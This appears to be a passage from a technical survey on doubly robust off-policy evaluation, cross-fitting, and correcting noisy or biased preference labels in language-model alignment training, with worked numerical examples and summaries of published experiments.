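$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)\big]-V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\Delta(x,a)\,\delta(x,a)\Big],\qquad \delta(x,a)=1-\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

The plug-in estimate has the same bias formula without $\delta$. The formula for importance weighting keeps $\delta$ but replaces $\Delta(x,a)$ with $-r(x,a)$. The doubly robust bias is zero if either the fitted reward or the logging probabilities are right, hence the name. It is also zero if the reward model is right for some actions and the logging probabilities are right for all the others.

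If both models are wrong, the product is smaller than the plug-in bias only when $\delta$ is between $-1$ and 1. Suppose the logging policy took B 1% of the time, but the analyst believes it was 2%. The weight is then 50 and the average estimate is 0.65, so the correction removes half of the error. If the analyst believes it was 0.5%, the weight is 200 and the average estimate is 0.2, as far below the truth as the plug-in estimate was above it. At 0.25%, the average estimate is $-0.4$, which is impossible for a reward between 0 and 1. Underestimating a small logging probability therefore causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor.

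### Orthogonality

Double robustness describes what happens when one model is exactly right. In practice both are usually somewhat wrong, and a related property, orthogonality, applies to that case. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, study how to estimate one number, such as a treatment effect, when the calculation needs auxiliary functions fitted by machine learning. These methods are regularized, so their errors usually shrink more slowly than the $1/\sqrt n$ of an ordinary average. If those errors carry over directly into the final estimate, its bias can be many times its standard error.

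An estimate is orthogonal if small errors in the auxiliary functions have no first-order effect on its average. To check this for the doubly robust estimator, scale both errors by a number $t$, so that the fitted reward is $r+t\Delta$ and the weights are wrong by a fraction $t\delta$. The bias is then

$$B(t)=t^2\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\Delta(x,a)\,\delta(x,a)\Big],\qquad B'(0)=0.$$

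Halving both errors cuts the doubly robust estimator's bias to a quarter. The plug-in bias is proportional to $t$, so it only halves when the model's error halves. Importance weighting with estimated probabilities isn't orthogonal either, and Ahrens and colleagues advise against combining it with generic machine-learning methods.

This gives a rough standard for how accurate the auxiliary models need to be. If both errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and becomes negligible next to the standard error. With 10,000 rows, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. One model's error can shrink more slowly if the other's shrinks correspondingly faster. However, Ahrens and colleagues point out that no known method meets this standard for functions of many variables unless the function has some simplifying structure, such as depending on only a few of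 those variables. They add that even with such structure, off-the-shelf software with default settings may fall short.

Orthogonality is weaker than double robustness. In *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation*, Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues (2016) prove that an estimating equation is doubly robust exactly when it is orthogonal and its average is a straight-line function of each auxiliary function while the other is at its true value. The result holds under mild conditions on the functions allowed. Orthogonality makes the slope zero at the truth, and a straight line with zero slope at one point is flat everywhere, so even a huge error in one function leaves the average unchanged if the other is correct. If the average is curved, orthogonality protects only against small errors.

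An example from Ahrens and colleagues shows the difference. Economists wanted to know how the pay offered for an online task affects the time it takes to find a worker. One orthogonal method predicts both pay and time from the task's description, then regresses the errors in the time predictions on the errors in the pay predictions. If the pay predictions are the best possible, mistakes in the time predictions cause no bias. But mistakes in the pay predictions cause bias even when the time predictions are perfect. If the variance of those mistakes is a quarter of the variance in pay that the description can't explain, the method recovers only $1/(1+\tfrac14)$, or 80%, of the true effect. Halving the mistakes raises this to $1/(1+\tfrac1{16})$, or 94%, because the bias of an orthogonal method falls quickly as the predictions improve.

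### Cross-fitting

The bias formula assumed that the analyst fitted the reward model on other data. If the analyst uses the same rows to fit the model and compute the correction, the residuals can be much smaller than the model's real errors. Suppose the thousand rows in the rare-action example belong to a thousand different job seekers, and a very flexible model memorizes every recorded reward but predicts 0.8 for B wherever B wasn't tried. All the residuals are zero, so the estimator corrects nothing. The estimate for "always B" is $0.99\times0.8+0.01\times0.5\approx0.80$, as bad as before.

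An accurate fitted model can still bias an estimate computed from the same rows. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a fitted function that equals the true function plus a small fraction of each row's noise. The fraction shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, so the function is very accurate by the usual measures. Yet reusing those rows for the final estimate produces a bias that grows relative to the standard error as $n$ increases.

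Cross-fitting prevents this without permanently setting any data aside. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts. For each part, they fit the reward model and the logging probabilities on the other four, then use them to compute the bracketed term of the doubly robust formula for each row in that part. The final estimate averages the terms from all five parts. In the memorizing example, a model fitted on the other parts would predict 0.8 for a held-out row with B, and the residual would again average $-0.3$.

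Ahrens and colleagues tested both ingredients in a simulation based on 9,915 American households. They estimated how eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan affects a household's financial assets. This effect is the difference in value between two fixed policies, "everyone eligible" and "no one eligible", and the simulated effect was \$6,889. They used random forests, which average many decision trees, as the auxiliary models.

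| Estimator | Cross-fitting | Bias | Standard deviation | Interval coverage (target 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Yes | \$47 | \$627 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust | No | \$142 | \$619 | 91.1% |
| Plug-in | Yes | \$595 | \$606 | 83.4% |
| Importance weighting | Yes | \$756 | \$842 | 85.1% |

The plug-in estimate was slightly less variable than the doubly robust one, but its bias was more than ten times as large. Cross-fitting alone did little to reduce the bias of the estimates that aren't orthogonal. Without it, the biases were \$644 for the plug-in estimate and \$747 for importance weighting. The comparison also favored these two estimates, because their intervals used the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which a real analyst would not know.

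Cross-fitting adds some randomness because the estimate depends on how the rows are randomly divided. In a study of hospital admissions and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues got estimates from \$3,204 to \$3,486 for one group under five divisions, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure and reporting the median.

### Variance and overlap

Removing the bias has a price. Take a policy that chooses one action in each context, and let $p(x)$ be the known probability that the logging policy took the same action. If $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of that action's reward, the variance that Dudík and colleagues derive becomes

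$$\frac1n\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[r(x,\pi(x))\big]}_{\text{differences between contexts}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{p(x)}\Big]}_{\text{reward noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\,\Delta(x,\pi(x))^2\Big]}_{\text{model error}}\Big).$$

Importance weighting has the same formula, with the whole reward $r$ in place of the error $\Delta$. The doubly robust estimator therefore has lower variance than importance weighting when the reward model is decent, but higher variance when the model's errors are larger than the rewards. Even with a perfect model, the reward noise remains, and the weights magnify it by $1/p$. For a given fitted model, the plug-in estimate varies only with the contexts in the log.

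For "always B", suppose each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so $\sigma^2=0.25$. With $p=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.3$, the noise term is 25 and the model-error term is 8.9. The standard error is $\sqrt{33.9/1000}\approx0.18$, compared with 0.22 for importance weighting and 0.16 for a doubly robust estimate with a perfect reward model. A 95% interval around 0.5 runs from about 0.14 to 0.86, so we can't rule out the fitted value of 0.8. We also can't reliably tell that A is better than B, because the difference is only 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 85,000 rows.

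The estimate becomes nearly useless when overlap is worse. Suppose the logging policy took B only once in a thousand decisions. About 37% of logs with 1,000 rows would contain no B, and the estimate would stay at 0.8. Another 37% would contain one such row, with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate would be either 0 or 1 depending on that row's reward. The estimator is still unbiased, but its standard error is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

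The logs without B are more misleading, because every row contributes exactly 0.8 and a standard error calculated from the spread of the rows would be zero. If the logging policy never took B, this would happen in every log, and the doubly robust estimate would equal the plug-in estimate. Analysts therefore need to check the weights and the number of relevant rows as well as the reported interval.

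### Repairs for large weights

Clipping caps the weights, which is equivalent to putting a floor under the logging probabilities. Dudík and colleagues note that it can reduce variance even when the exact probabilities are known. But the floor is a deliberate error in those probabilities, so by the product formula it adds bias where the reward model is also wrong. In the rare-action example, a floor of 2% halves B's weight and leaves half of the model's error in the estimate.

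Switching to the model is a more drastic repair. Wherever a weight exceeds a threshold, the analyst drops the correction and uses only the fitted reward, which brings back all of the model's error for those actions. If the threshold is below 100, the estimate for B goes back to 0.8.

Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of residuals by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This helps because the number of relevant rows varies by chance. If the log contained 14 rows with B instead of ten, again with a mean residual of $-0.3$, the ordinary correction would be $-0.42$ and the estimate 0.38, but the self-normalised correction would still be $-0.3$. Self-normalisation also cancels the error when all the logging probabilities are wrong by the same constant factor.

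Self-normalisation introduces bias because it divides one random quantity by another. In a log with a single row, the weight cancels and the correction is that row's residual, whichever policy the analyst is evaluating. On average, this is the correction for the logging policy. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so it matters mainly when a few rows have most of the total weight.

The table compares the repairs for "always B". The total error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and standard error.

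| Estimate | Weight on each B row | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, or switching to the model | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Doubly robust, floor of 5% | 20 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust, floor of 2% | 50 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Doubly robust, no floor | 100 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Doubly robust, self-normalised | 100 before normalising | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
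| Importance weighting | 100 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The standard error of the plug-in estimate is zero here because there is only one context and the fitted model is given. Self-normalisation adds no bias because only one action, B, has a positive weight, and logs without any B are extremely rare.

Clipping at 2% is about as accurate as no clipping, but its bias of 0.15 accounts for nearly three quarters of its mean squared error. If the model's error had been 0.05 instead of 0.3, the plug-in estimate would have been the most accurate in the table. Choosing the best floor therefore requires knowing how wrong the model is for rare actions, and the log has too few rows with those actions to estimate this.

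### Known and unknown logging probabilities

When the logging probabilities are known, $\delta$ is zero and the estimate is unbiased for a fixed policy, however bad the reward model is. The reward model affects only the variance. The probabilities are known by design in randomized trials, and also on websites that record the probability of each choice. Overlap is still necessary, so the logging policy has to be random, as Bastani and colleagues point out.

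Dudík and colleagues tested the case where the logging probabilities are known on nine public classification datasets. They trained a classifier to serve as the policy, then simulated a log by picking one class at random for each example and revealing only whether it was correct. The plug-in estimate, based on a linear model, had by far the largest bias. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller total error. However, overlap was good: the simulated logging policy chose uniformly among 4 to 26 classes, so no weight exceeded 26.

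When the probabilities are unknown, the analyst must estimate them from the recorded contexts and actions, and the product formula applies in full. Only one of the two models then has to be right, but neither can correct for an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the reward, such as the patients' frailty in the earlier drug example.

The probability of any response can be computed from a language model, so the logging probabilities are available if the analyst has the model that produced the data and knows its sampling settings. The weights can still be very large. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces, so a new policy that makes each of 200 pieces 2% more likely gives the whole response a weight of 52. KL regularization limits the weights. For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier bound of $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2.7 at $\beta=1$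 but 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The weights for best-of-N sampling can be computed without response probabilities, because they depend only on how a response's score ranks among the reference model's responses.

Xu and colleagues extend the estimator to comparisons. Let $\hat g(x,a,a')$ be the fitted probability that a judge prefers response $a$ to $a'$, and let $z$ be 1 if the judge chose the first of the two logged responses and 0 otherwise. The plug-in part is the average fitted probability that a response from the new policy beats a logged one. The correction for each row is

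$$\tfrac12\,\big(\hat w^{(1)}-\hat w^{(2)}\big)\,\big(z-\hat g(x,a^{(1)},a^{(2)})\big),$$

where $\hat w^{(1)}$ and $\hat w^{(2)}$ are the weights of the two responses. If the new policy favours the first response more than the second, and the first wins more often than the model predicted, the estimate rises. A row whose responses have equal weights adds no correction.

When another model or an unknown mixture wrote the responses, Xu and colleagues estimate the logging probabilities by fine-tuning a language model on the logged responses. They tested how errors in the logging probabilities and the preference model affect the estimate, using film reviews for which they controlled both the model that wrote them and the rule that labelled the more positive one as preferred. The true probability that the new policy's review would win was 0.681. They spoiled the preference model by replacing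 its predictions with random numbers, and the logging probabilities by using the language model before fine-tuning. With both spoiled, the estimate's error was large and hardly fell after 800 comparisons. With either one correct, the error was much smaller, and with both correct it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. The test confirms the theory when one component is exactly right. A fine-tuned copy of an unknown model would be only approximately right, so the estimate would still have an error that depends on the product of the two components' errors.

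## Which kinds of feedback noise can debiasing remove?

A doubly robust estimator corrects the fitted reward towards the recorded labels, so if the labels are systematically wrong, the estimate converges to the wrong value. Suppose raters in the rare-action example gave B an average reward of 0.8 because they liked its confident tone, although its true mean reward is 0.5. A fitted reward of 0.8 then matches the average of the ten recorded rewards, so the residuals average zero and the estimate for "always B" stays at 0.8. A better model would not help, because if it correctly predicted 0.5, the correction would add 0.3 and bring the estimate back to 0.8.

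More data doesn't help either. Write $\tilde r(x,a)$ for the mean recorded reward. With correct logging probabilities and an ever longer log, the formula that Dudík and colleagues use converges to

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\tilde r(x,a)\Big]=V(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\big(\tilde r(x,a)-r(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

Debiasing removes the reward model's error but leaves all of the labels' error. *CANDOR* (2024), which adds annotators' judgements about untaken actions to a log, therefore treats annotation error and reward-model error as separate problems. Whether label errors lead to a worse policy depends on whether they change how the actions rank.

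### Random flips

The simplest kind of noise is a slip that reverses a rater's choice with probability $e$, whatever the prompt and responses. If the rater truly prefers response $a$ to $a'$ with probability $p$, the log shows $a$ winning with probability

$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=(1-2e)\,p+e.$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $q$ exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does, so the noise preserves the order within each pair but not the margins. The table shows the result of a Bradley-Terry fit to each pair when $e=0.2$.

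| True margin in reward | True chance of winning | Recorded chance | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| Very large | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

These fitted margins are inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model, which requires A's margin over C to equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. Here 0.57 and 0.99 add up to 1.56, not 1.22. No set of rewards reproduces all three recorded frequencies, so the model is misspecified even if it described the raters perfectly before the flips. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes the same weakness in the chess rating system, which uses the same formula. Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order when log-odds don't add up, even if the players have a consistent order.

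Whether flips change the overall ranking of responses depends on which pairs the log contains. Suppose both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference model, and the reward model can take any form. With unlimited data, the best fit $s$ satisfies, for every response $i$,

$$\sum_j\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_j\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)\,q_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the recorded chance that $i$ beats $j$. The left side rises with $s_i$, so the fit ranks responses by their average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies this as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Random flips turn each average win rate $W$ into $(1-2e)W+e$, which leaves the ranking intact.

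Flips can change the ranking if the log compares some pairs far more often than others. Take four responses with true rewards of 3.0 (A), 2.8 (B), 1.4 (C) and 0 (D), and a log that compares only A with D, C with D, and B with C. At a flip rate of $e=0.2$, the fit puts A 1.22 above D, C 0.76 above D, and B 0.76 above C. B is therefore 1.52 above D and ranks first, because flips shrink large margins by a greater proportion than small ones. A reward model with too few parameters can also rank responses wrongly, because it can't fit all the shrunken margins at once.

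When the noise preserves the ranking of responses, training still helps. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any fitted reward with the right order gives a KL-regularized policy that beats the reference model. However, training may move too little probability towards better responses. At $\beta=1$, a true margin of 3 should multiply the odds of the better response over the worse one by 20, but a fitted margin of 1.22 multiplies them by only 3.4. A smaller $\beta$ can make up for some of this, but no single value restores both a margin of 1 and a margin of 3.

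### Noise that changes the order

Other kinds of noise depend on the response, the context or the person judging. The table sorts them by how they affect the order.

| Kind of noise | Order within a pair | Ranking of all responses | Information that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at one rate | Kept | Often kept | Items with known answers |
| Preference for the answer shown first | Kept on average if the order is random | Often kept | The same pair in both orders |
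| More flips for some responses than others | Kept if every rate is below 50% | Can change | Flip rates for each type of response |
| Preference for a feature such as length | Can reverse | Can change | Judgements free of that preference |
| Raters with different values | Majority can oppose the average reward | Can change | Who judged, and how strongly they felt |

Nishimori and colleagues show that label flips that depend on a response's position are equivalent to random flips at the average rate, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. As another case of one-sided noise, they mention an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's. But that preference depends on which model wrote the answer, not on its position, so shuffling doesn't remove it. Such an annotator also reverses every label for which the older model was better, and the theory holds only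 if both error rates are below one half.

Unequal flip rates can change the ranking even if no pair has a wrong majority. For example, a technical answer might beat an ordinary one by a reward margin of 3, while a simple answer beats the same ordinary one by 1. Raters can't follow the technical answer and get 40% of its comparisons wrong, but they make no mistakes about the simple one. The fitted margins are then 0.37 and 1, so the simple answer ranks first if the log rarely compares it directly with the technical one.

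Recorded outcomes can have the same problem. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) models success-or-failure records whose error rates depend on the treatment. If treatment $t$ has a true success rate of $p_t$, a chance $\alpha_t$ that a failure is recorded as a success, and a chance $\beta_t$ that a success is recorded as a failure, its recorded success rate is $\alpha_t+(1-\alpha_t-\beta_t)\,p_t$. Suppose drug 1 works for 60% of patients and drug 2 for 50%, with $\alpha_t=0.05$ for both. If 30% of drug 1's successes are recorded as failures but only 10% of drug 2's are, the recorded success rates are 44% and 47.5%, so drug 2 wrongly appears better.

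A consistent preference for length is harder to detect, because it can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If raters add a bonus of 1 to the longer answer, and the shorter one is truly better by 0.5, the longer one wins 62% of the time. The labels then look exactly like accurate labels for a different reward, so checking the fit or the residuals won't reveal the bias. AI judges often have biases of this kind. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists preferences for longer answers, for the answer shown first and for answers from models similar to the judge.

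Disagreement between people can make the fitted reward differ from the average true reward, even though it is not an error in anyone's label. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 6. B's average reward is 0.6 higher, yet A wins 57% of the comparisons, because a rater who prefers a response by 6 units is only slightly more likely to choose it than one who prefers it by 3. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to such a group ranks responses by Borda count, which can differ from ranking them by average reward. Collecting more careful labels from the same people would not change the result.

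### Correcting for an estimated flip rate

If the error rates are known, they can be inverted. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, do this for tasks with right and wrong answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The true reward $r^*$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, but a reward model accepts wrong responses at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at rate $\rho^-$. The average observed reward is therefore $\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$, and the corrected reward is

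$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

The outside information is a set of problems with known answers. El Mansouri and colleagues took 20% of the dataset, corrupted half of the correct answers to get a balanced sample, and counted the reward model's mistakes. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Debiasing changes the reward for an acceptance from this model to 1.67 and the reward for a rejection to −0.03, so that the average reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

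The correction raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 52.5% to 59.2% for a small Llama model trained with AceMath-7B-RM, and from 70.9% to 73.2% for a small Qwen model. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the correction raised accuracy from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama and from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen.

The correction applies the same increasing linear function to every reward, so these gains can't come from a better ranking of responses. The version of GRPO behind these results trains on the reward minus the group's average. Subtracting the average cancels $\rho^+$ in the correction's numerator, so the correction only multiplies every difference by $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$, or 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. This has the same effect as lowering the KL weight and taking larger steps. In one test with artificial noise, the Llama model reached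 71.0% with corrected rewards and 65.7% with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but the stronger updates may explain part of the gain. An uncorrected run with a carefully tuned KL weight and step size would help separate the two effects.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the correction completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace that divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards.

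If the estimated error rates are wrong, the multiplier is wrong, but the order stays the same unless the estimates add up to more than one. The more serious risk is that one pair of rates doesn't describe all responses. Suppose a reward model accepts 61% of correct answers and 61% of wrong answers that are neatly laid out. These two groups have the same average reward both before and after the correction, even if the overall error rates are exactly right.

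For comparisons, a known flip rate allows a similar correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, which replaces the loss on each comparison with

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{recorded label})-e\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e}.$$

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. At $e=0.4$ its two weights are 3 and −2, so it is much noisier than the original loss, and at $e=0.5$ the labels contain no information.

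Choice frequencies for one pair aren't enough to estimate the flip rate $e$. A response that wins 60% of recorded comparisons might truly win 60% with no flips, or 67% with 20% flips. In principle, developers could estimate the rate from how far margins fail to add up across pairs, but only if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly. In practice, they often tune the assumed rate, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. That paper proves that its own loss tolerates an assumed rate that is too high if one response in each pair is always truly better.

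That condition matters when people's judgements are uncertain. When the true flip rate is 20% and the assumed rate is 25%, a true margin of 1 is fitted as 1.25. A true margin of 3 gives a recorded win rate of 77%, above the 75% maximum possible at the assumed rate, so the fitted margin grows without limit. If the assumed rate is 10% instead, true margins of 1 and 3 are fitted as 0.72 and 1.65. In every case, the better response in each pair still scores higher.

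Robust DPO helped much more in one experiment than in another. Wang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and tuned each method's settings. A Llama model beat its untrained version 70% of the time after ordinary DPO, 84% after robust DPO and 86% with their own loss. Nishimori and colleagues also flipped 40% of the labels in a sample from Anthropic's dialogue data, but gave robust DPO the true flip rate and fixed $\beta$ at 0.1. Robust DPO won 79.7% of comparisons with a reference answer, and ordinary DPO won 79.6%. Robust DPO barely helped there even with the true flip rate, so its larger gain in the first experiment may depend on the other settings.

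Some newer methods estimate the reliability of each label instead of a common error rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and fits the weights together with the policy. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy's current margin to treat each label as correct, flipped or a tie. Both methods use the other labels to identify the bad ones, so Luo and colleagues' proof requires an initial fit that points in the right direction. In their language-model test, flipping 10% to 30% of the labels did not lower the win rate. But if most raters favour longer answers, the initial fit does too, and the labels that contradict it include the correct ones.

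### Combining AI labels with human labels

A sample of trusted labels can reveal systematic errors without a model of how they arise. Xia and colleagues start from a large set of $N$ comparisons labelled by an AI judge and a smaller set of $n$ comparisons with labels from both the judge and people. Their first method, debiased DPO (DDPO), estimates on the smaller set how much the judge's labels distort the training loss, then subtracts that amount. With $\hat z$ for the judge's label, $z$ for the human label and $\ell_i(\pi;z)$ for the DPO loss on comparison $i$, the corrected loss is

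$$\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{AI set}}\ell_i(\pi;\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{human set}}w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\pi;\hat z_i)-\ell_i(\pi;z_i)\big].$$

The weight $w_i$ is needed when different models wrote the responses in the two sets. It is the probability of the two responses under the model that wrote the AI set's responses, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human set's. Like a doubly robust estimator, this method adds a weighted correction to a prediction, but here the correction compares the judge with people.

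A simpler problem shows how much the AI labels add. Suppose we want to know how often people prefer the longer answer, and one model wrote all the responses, so every weight is 1. The AI judge chooses the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In 500 further pairs, the judge again chooses it 70% of the time, but people choose it only 45% of the time. The corrected estimate is $70-(70-45)=45\%$. If the judge and people disagree on 30% of pairs, the estimate's standard error is 2.2 percentage points, the same as for the 500 human labels alone, so the 10,000 AI labels add no precision. With a better judge that chooses the longer answer 48% of the time and disagrees with people on 5% of pairs, the standard error is 1.1 points, about the same as for 2,000 human labels alone.

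Xia and colleagues' bound on DDPO's regret has the same pattern. The part due to the human sample is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. DDPO therefore tolerates a biased judge, but it saves few human labels when the judge often disagrees with people.

In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated the judge by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the comparisons. In a further dialogue test, a small Qwen model served as the judge and a larger one stood in for people. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. Where an experiment used two sampling temperatures, the table gives win rates at the lower one. The opponents differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

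| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first three rows use random flips, which tend to preserve the order, so they don't test the systematic bias that motivates the method. They also lack a comparison with DPO trained on the restored 20% alone. That comparison matters because, when the true win rate is near 50%, using the human labels alone would estimate it more precisely than combining them with the flipped labels. The correct label then has a variance of 0.25, while the difference between it and a randomly flipped label has a variance of 0.40. The last row tests systematic bias better, although the larger Qwen model also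 judged the final answers. It shows that DDPO can recover a stronger model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

The second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), directly estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's response to the reference model's, without needing the Bradley-Terry model. At each step, the policy writes new responses, the judge compares them with the reference model's, and DIPO uses the human-labelled set to make a weighted estimate of the judge's bias. In its regret bound, errors in the weights and in the judge's preferences appear only as a product, as in other orthogonal estimators. Unlike DDPO's weights, which stay the same throughout training, DIPO's weights depend on the policy being trained and can become large as it moves away from the model behind the human-labelled responses.

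In a summary-writing test, one AI model acted as the judge and another stood in for people. DIPO won 79.0% of comparisons, while the uncorrected method won 77.6%. Adding a separate estimate based only on the trusted labels raised DIPO's win rate to 82.4%, which suggests that the basic correction gave those labels too little weight.

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If people also favour long answers, the corrected policy will too. The weights adjust for differences in who wrote the responses, but not for differences in the prompts. If the human-labelled set has few medical questions, for example, a bias that affects only medical answers can remain.

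### Using response times

Response times give information about how strongly a rater prefers one option, which a single choice does not. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for the two options builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The average speed of the build-up is the difference in reward, $r$. With the threshold set to 1, a choice $Y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a decision time $T$ satisfy

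$$\mathbb{E}[Y]=\tanh(r),\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{\tanh(r)}{r},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

Choices alone barely distinguish strong preferences from very strong ones. In this model, the better option is chosen 98.2% of the time at $r=2$ and 99.8% at $r=3$, but the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.33.

A log usually contains each pair only once, so $\mathbb{E}[T]$ has to come from a fitted model $\hat t$. Dividing by $\hat t$ would pass its errors straight on to the reward. Sawarni and colleagues first fit a rough reward $\hat r_0$ to the choices, then choose the final reward $r$ to minimize the average of

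$$\big(Y-(T-\hat t\,)\,\hat r_0-r\,\hat t\,\big)^2.$$

This loss is orthogonal, so the error in its estimate of $r$ is proportional to the product of the errors in $\hat t$ and $\hat r_0$. For example, if the true $r$ is 2, $\hat t$ is 10% too high and $\hat r_0$ is 10% too low, simple division gives 1.82, while the orthogonal loss gives 1.98.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices and response times, including a set based on real pairs of generated images. In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons and a threshold of 2.5, the mean squared error of the fitted reward was 20.2 with choices alone, 13.2 with simple division and 10.1 with the orthogonal loss. The corresponding regrets were 0.376, 0.317 and 0.309. Using response times lowered regret, but the orthogonal loss improved on simple division mainly in the accuracy of the reward. Because the simulated raters followed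 the assumed model exactly, these results don't show how well the model describes real raters.

The recorded time also includes a delay for reading the options, which the analyst has to subtract. The loss protects against errors in the predicted time but not in the recorded time, so a mistake in this delay can have more than the second-order effect that Sawarni and colleagues state. If the recorded times are 10% too long, a model fitted to them is also 10% too high, so $T-\hat t$ averages zero and the estimate is again 1.82. Reading delays that grow with length would make preferences between long answers look weaker than they are.

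Such timing errors change the estimated strength of a preference but not its direction, which comes from the choices. For the same reason, response times can't correct a rater's bias towards longer answers. If the rater quickly picks the longer answer every time, the method fits a strong preference for long answers.

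## Does debiasing give better policies or only better estimates of them?

A doubly robust estimate is nearly unbiased for a policy fixed in advance, but a search estimates the value of every policy and keeps the one with the highest estimate. Unbiased estimates still have random errors, so the search tends to pick a policy whose value is overestimated, which is the winner's curse again. The importance weights make those errors larger.

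### The highest of ten debiased estimates

In the earlier log of 1,000 rows, the common action A is worth 0.6 and each of the ten rare actions is worth 0.5, but the fitted reward for B, one of the rare actions, is 0.8. With known logging probabilities, the doubly robust estimate for each action is right on average. If rewards are 0 or 1, its standard error is 0.18 for B, 0.16 for each of the other nine rare actions and 0.02 for A.

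The highest of the ten rare actions' estimates is then about 0.75 on average, while A's estimate stays close to 0.6. B's estimate is below 0.6 about 71% of the time, and each of the other nine rare actions' estimates is below it about 74% of the time. All ten are below 0.6 in only $0.74^9\times0.71\approx5\%$ of logs. Choosing the highest doubly robust estimate therefore picks a worse action than A about 95% of the time, with an expected regret of 0.095. The plug-in rule always picks B, with a regret of 0.1. The error in the reported value also shrinks only slightly, from 0.30 too high to about 0.25 too high.

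The fitted reward was already right for nine of the ten corrected actions. If it had been right for B too, the plug-in rule would have chosen A in every log, while the doubly robust rule would still have chosen a rare action about 95% of the time. This comparison assumes an accurate model. A model that only averaged each action's ten recorded rewards would be just as noisy as the doubly robust estimates. The plug-in rule has an advantage here only if the model also learns from other rows, such as those with similar actions.

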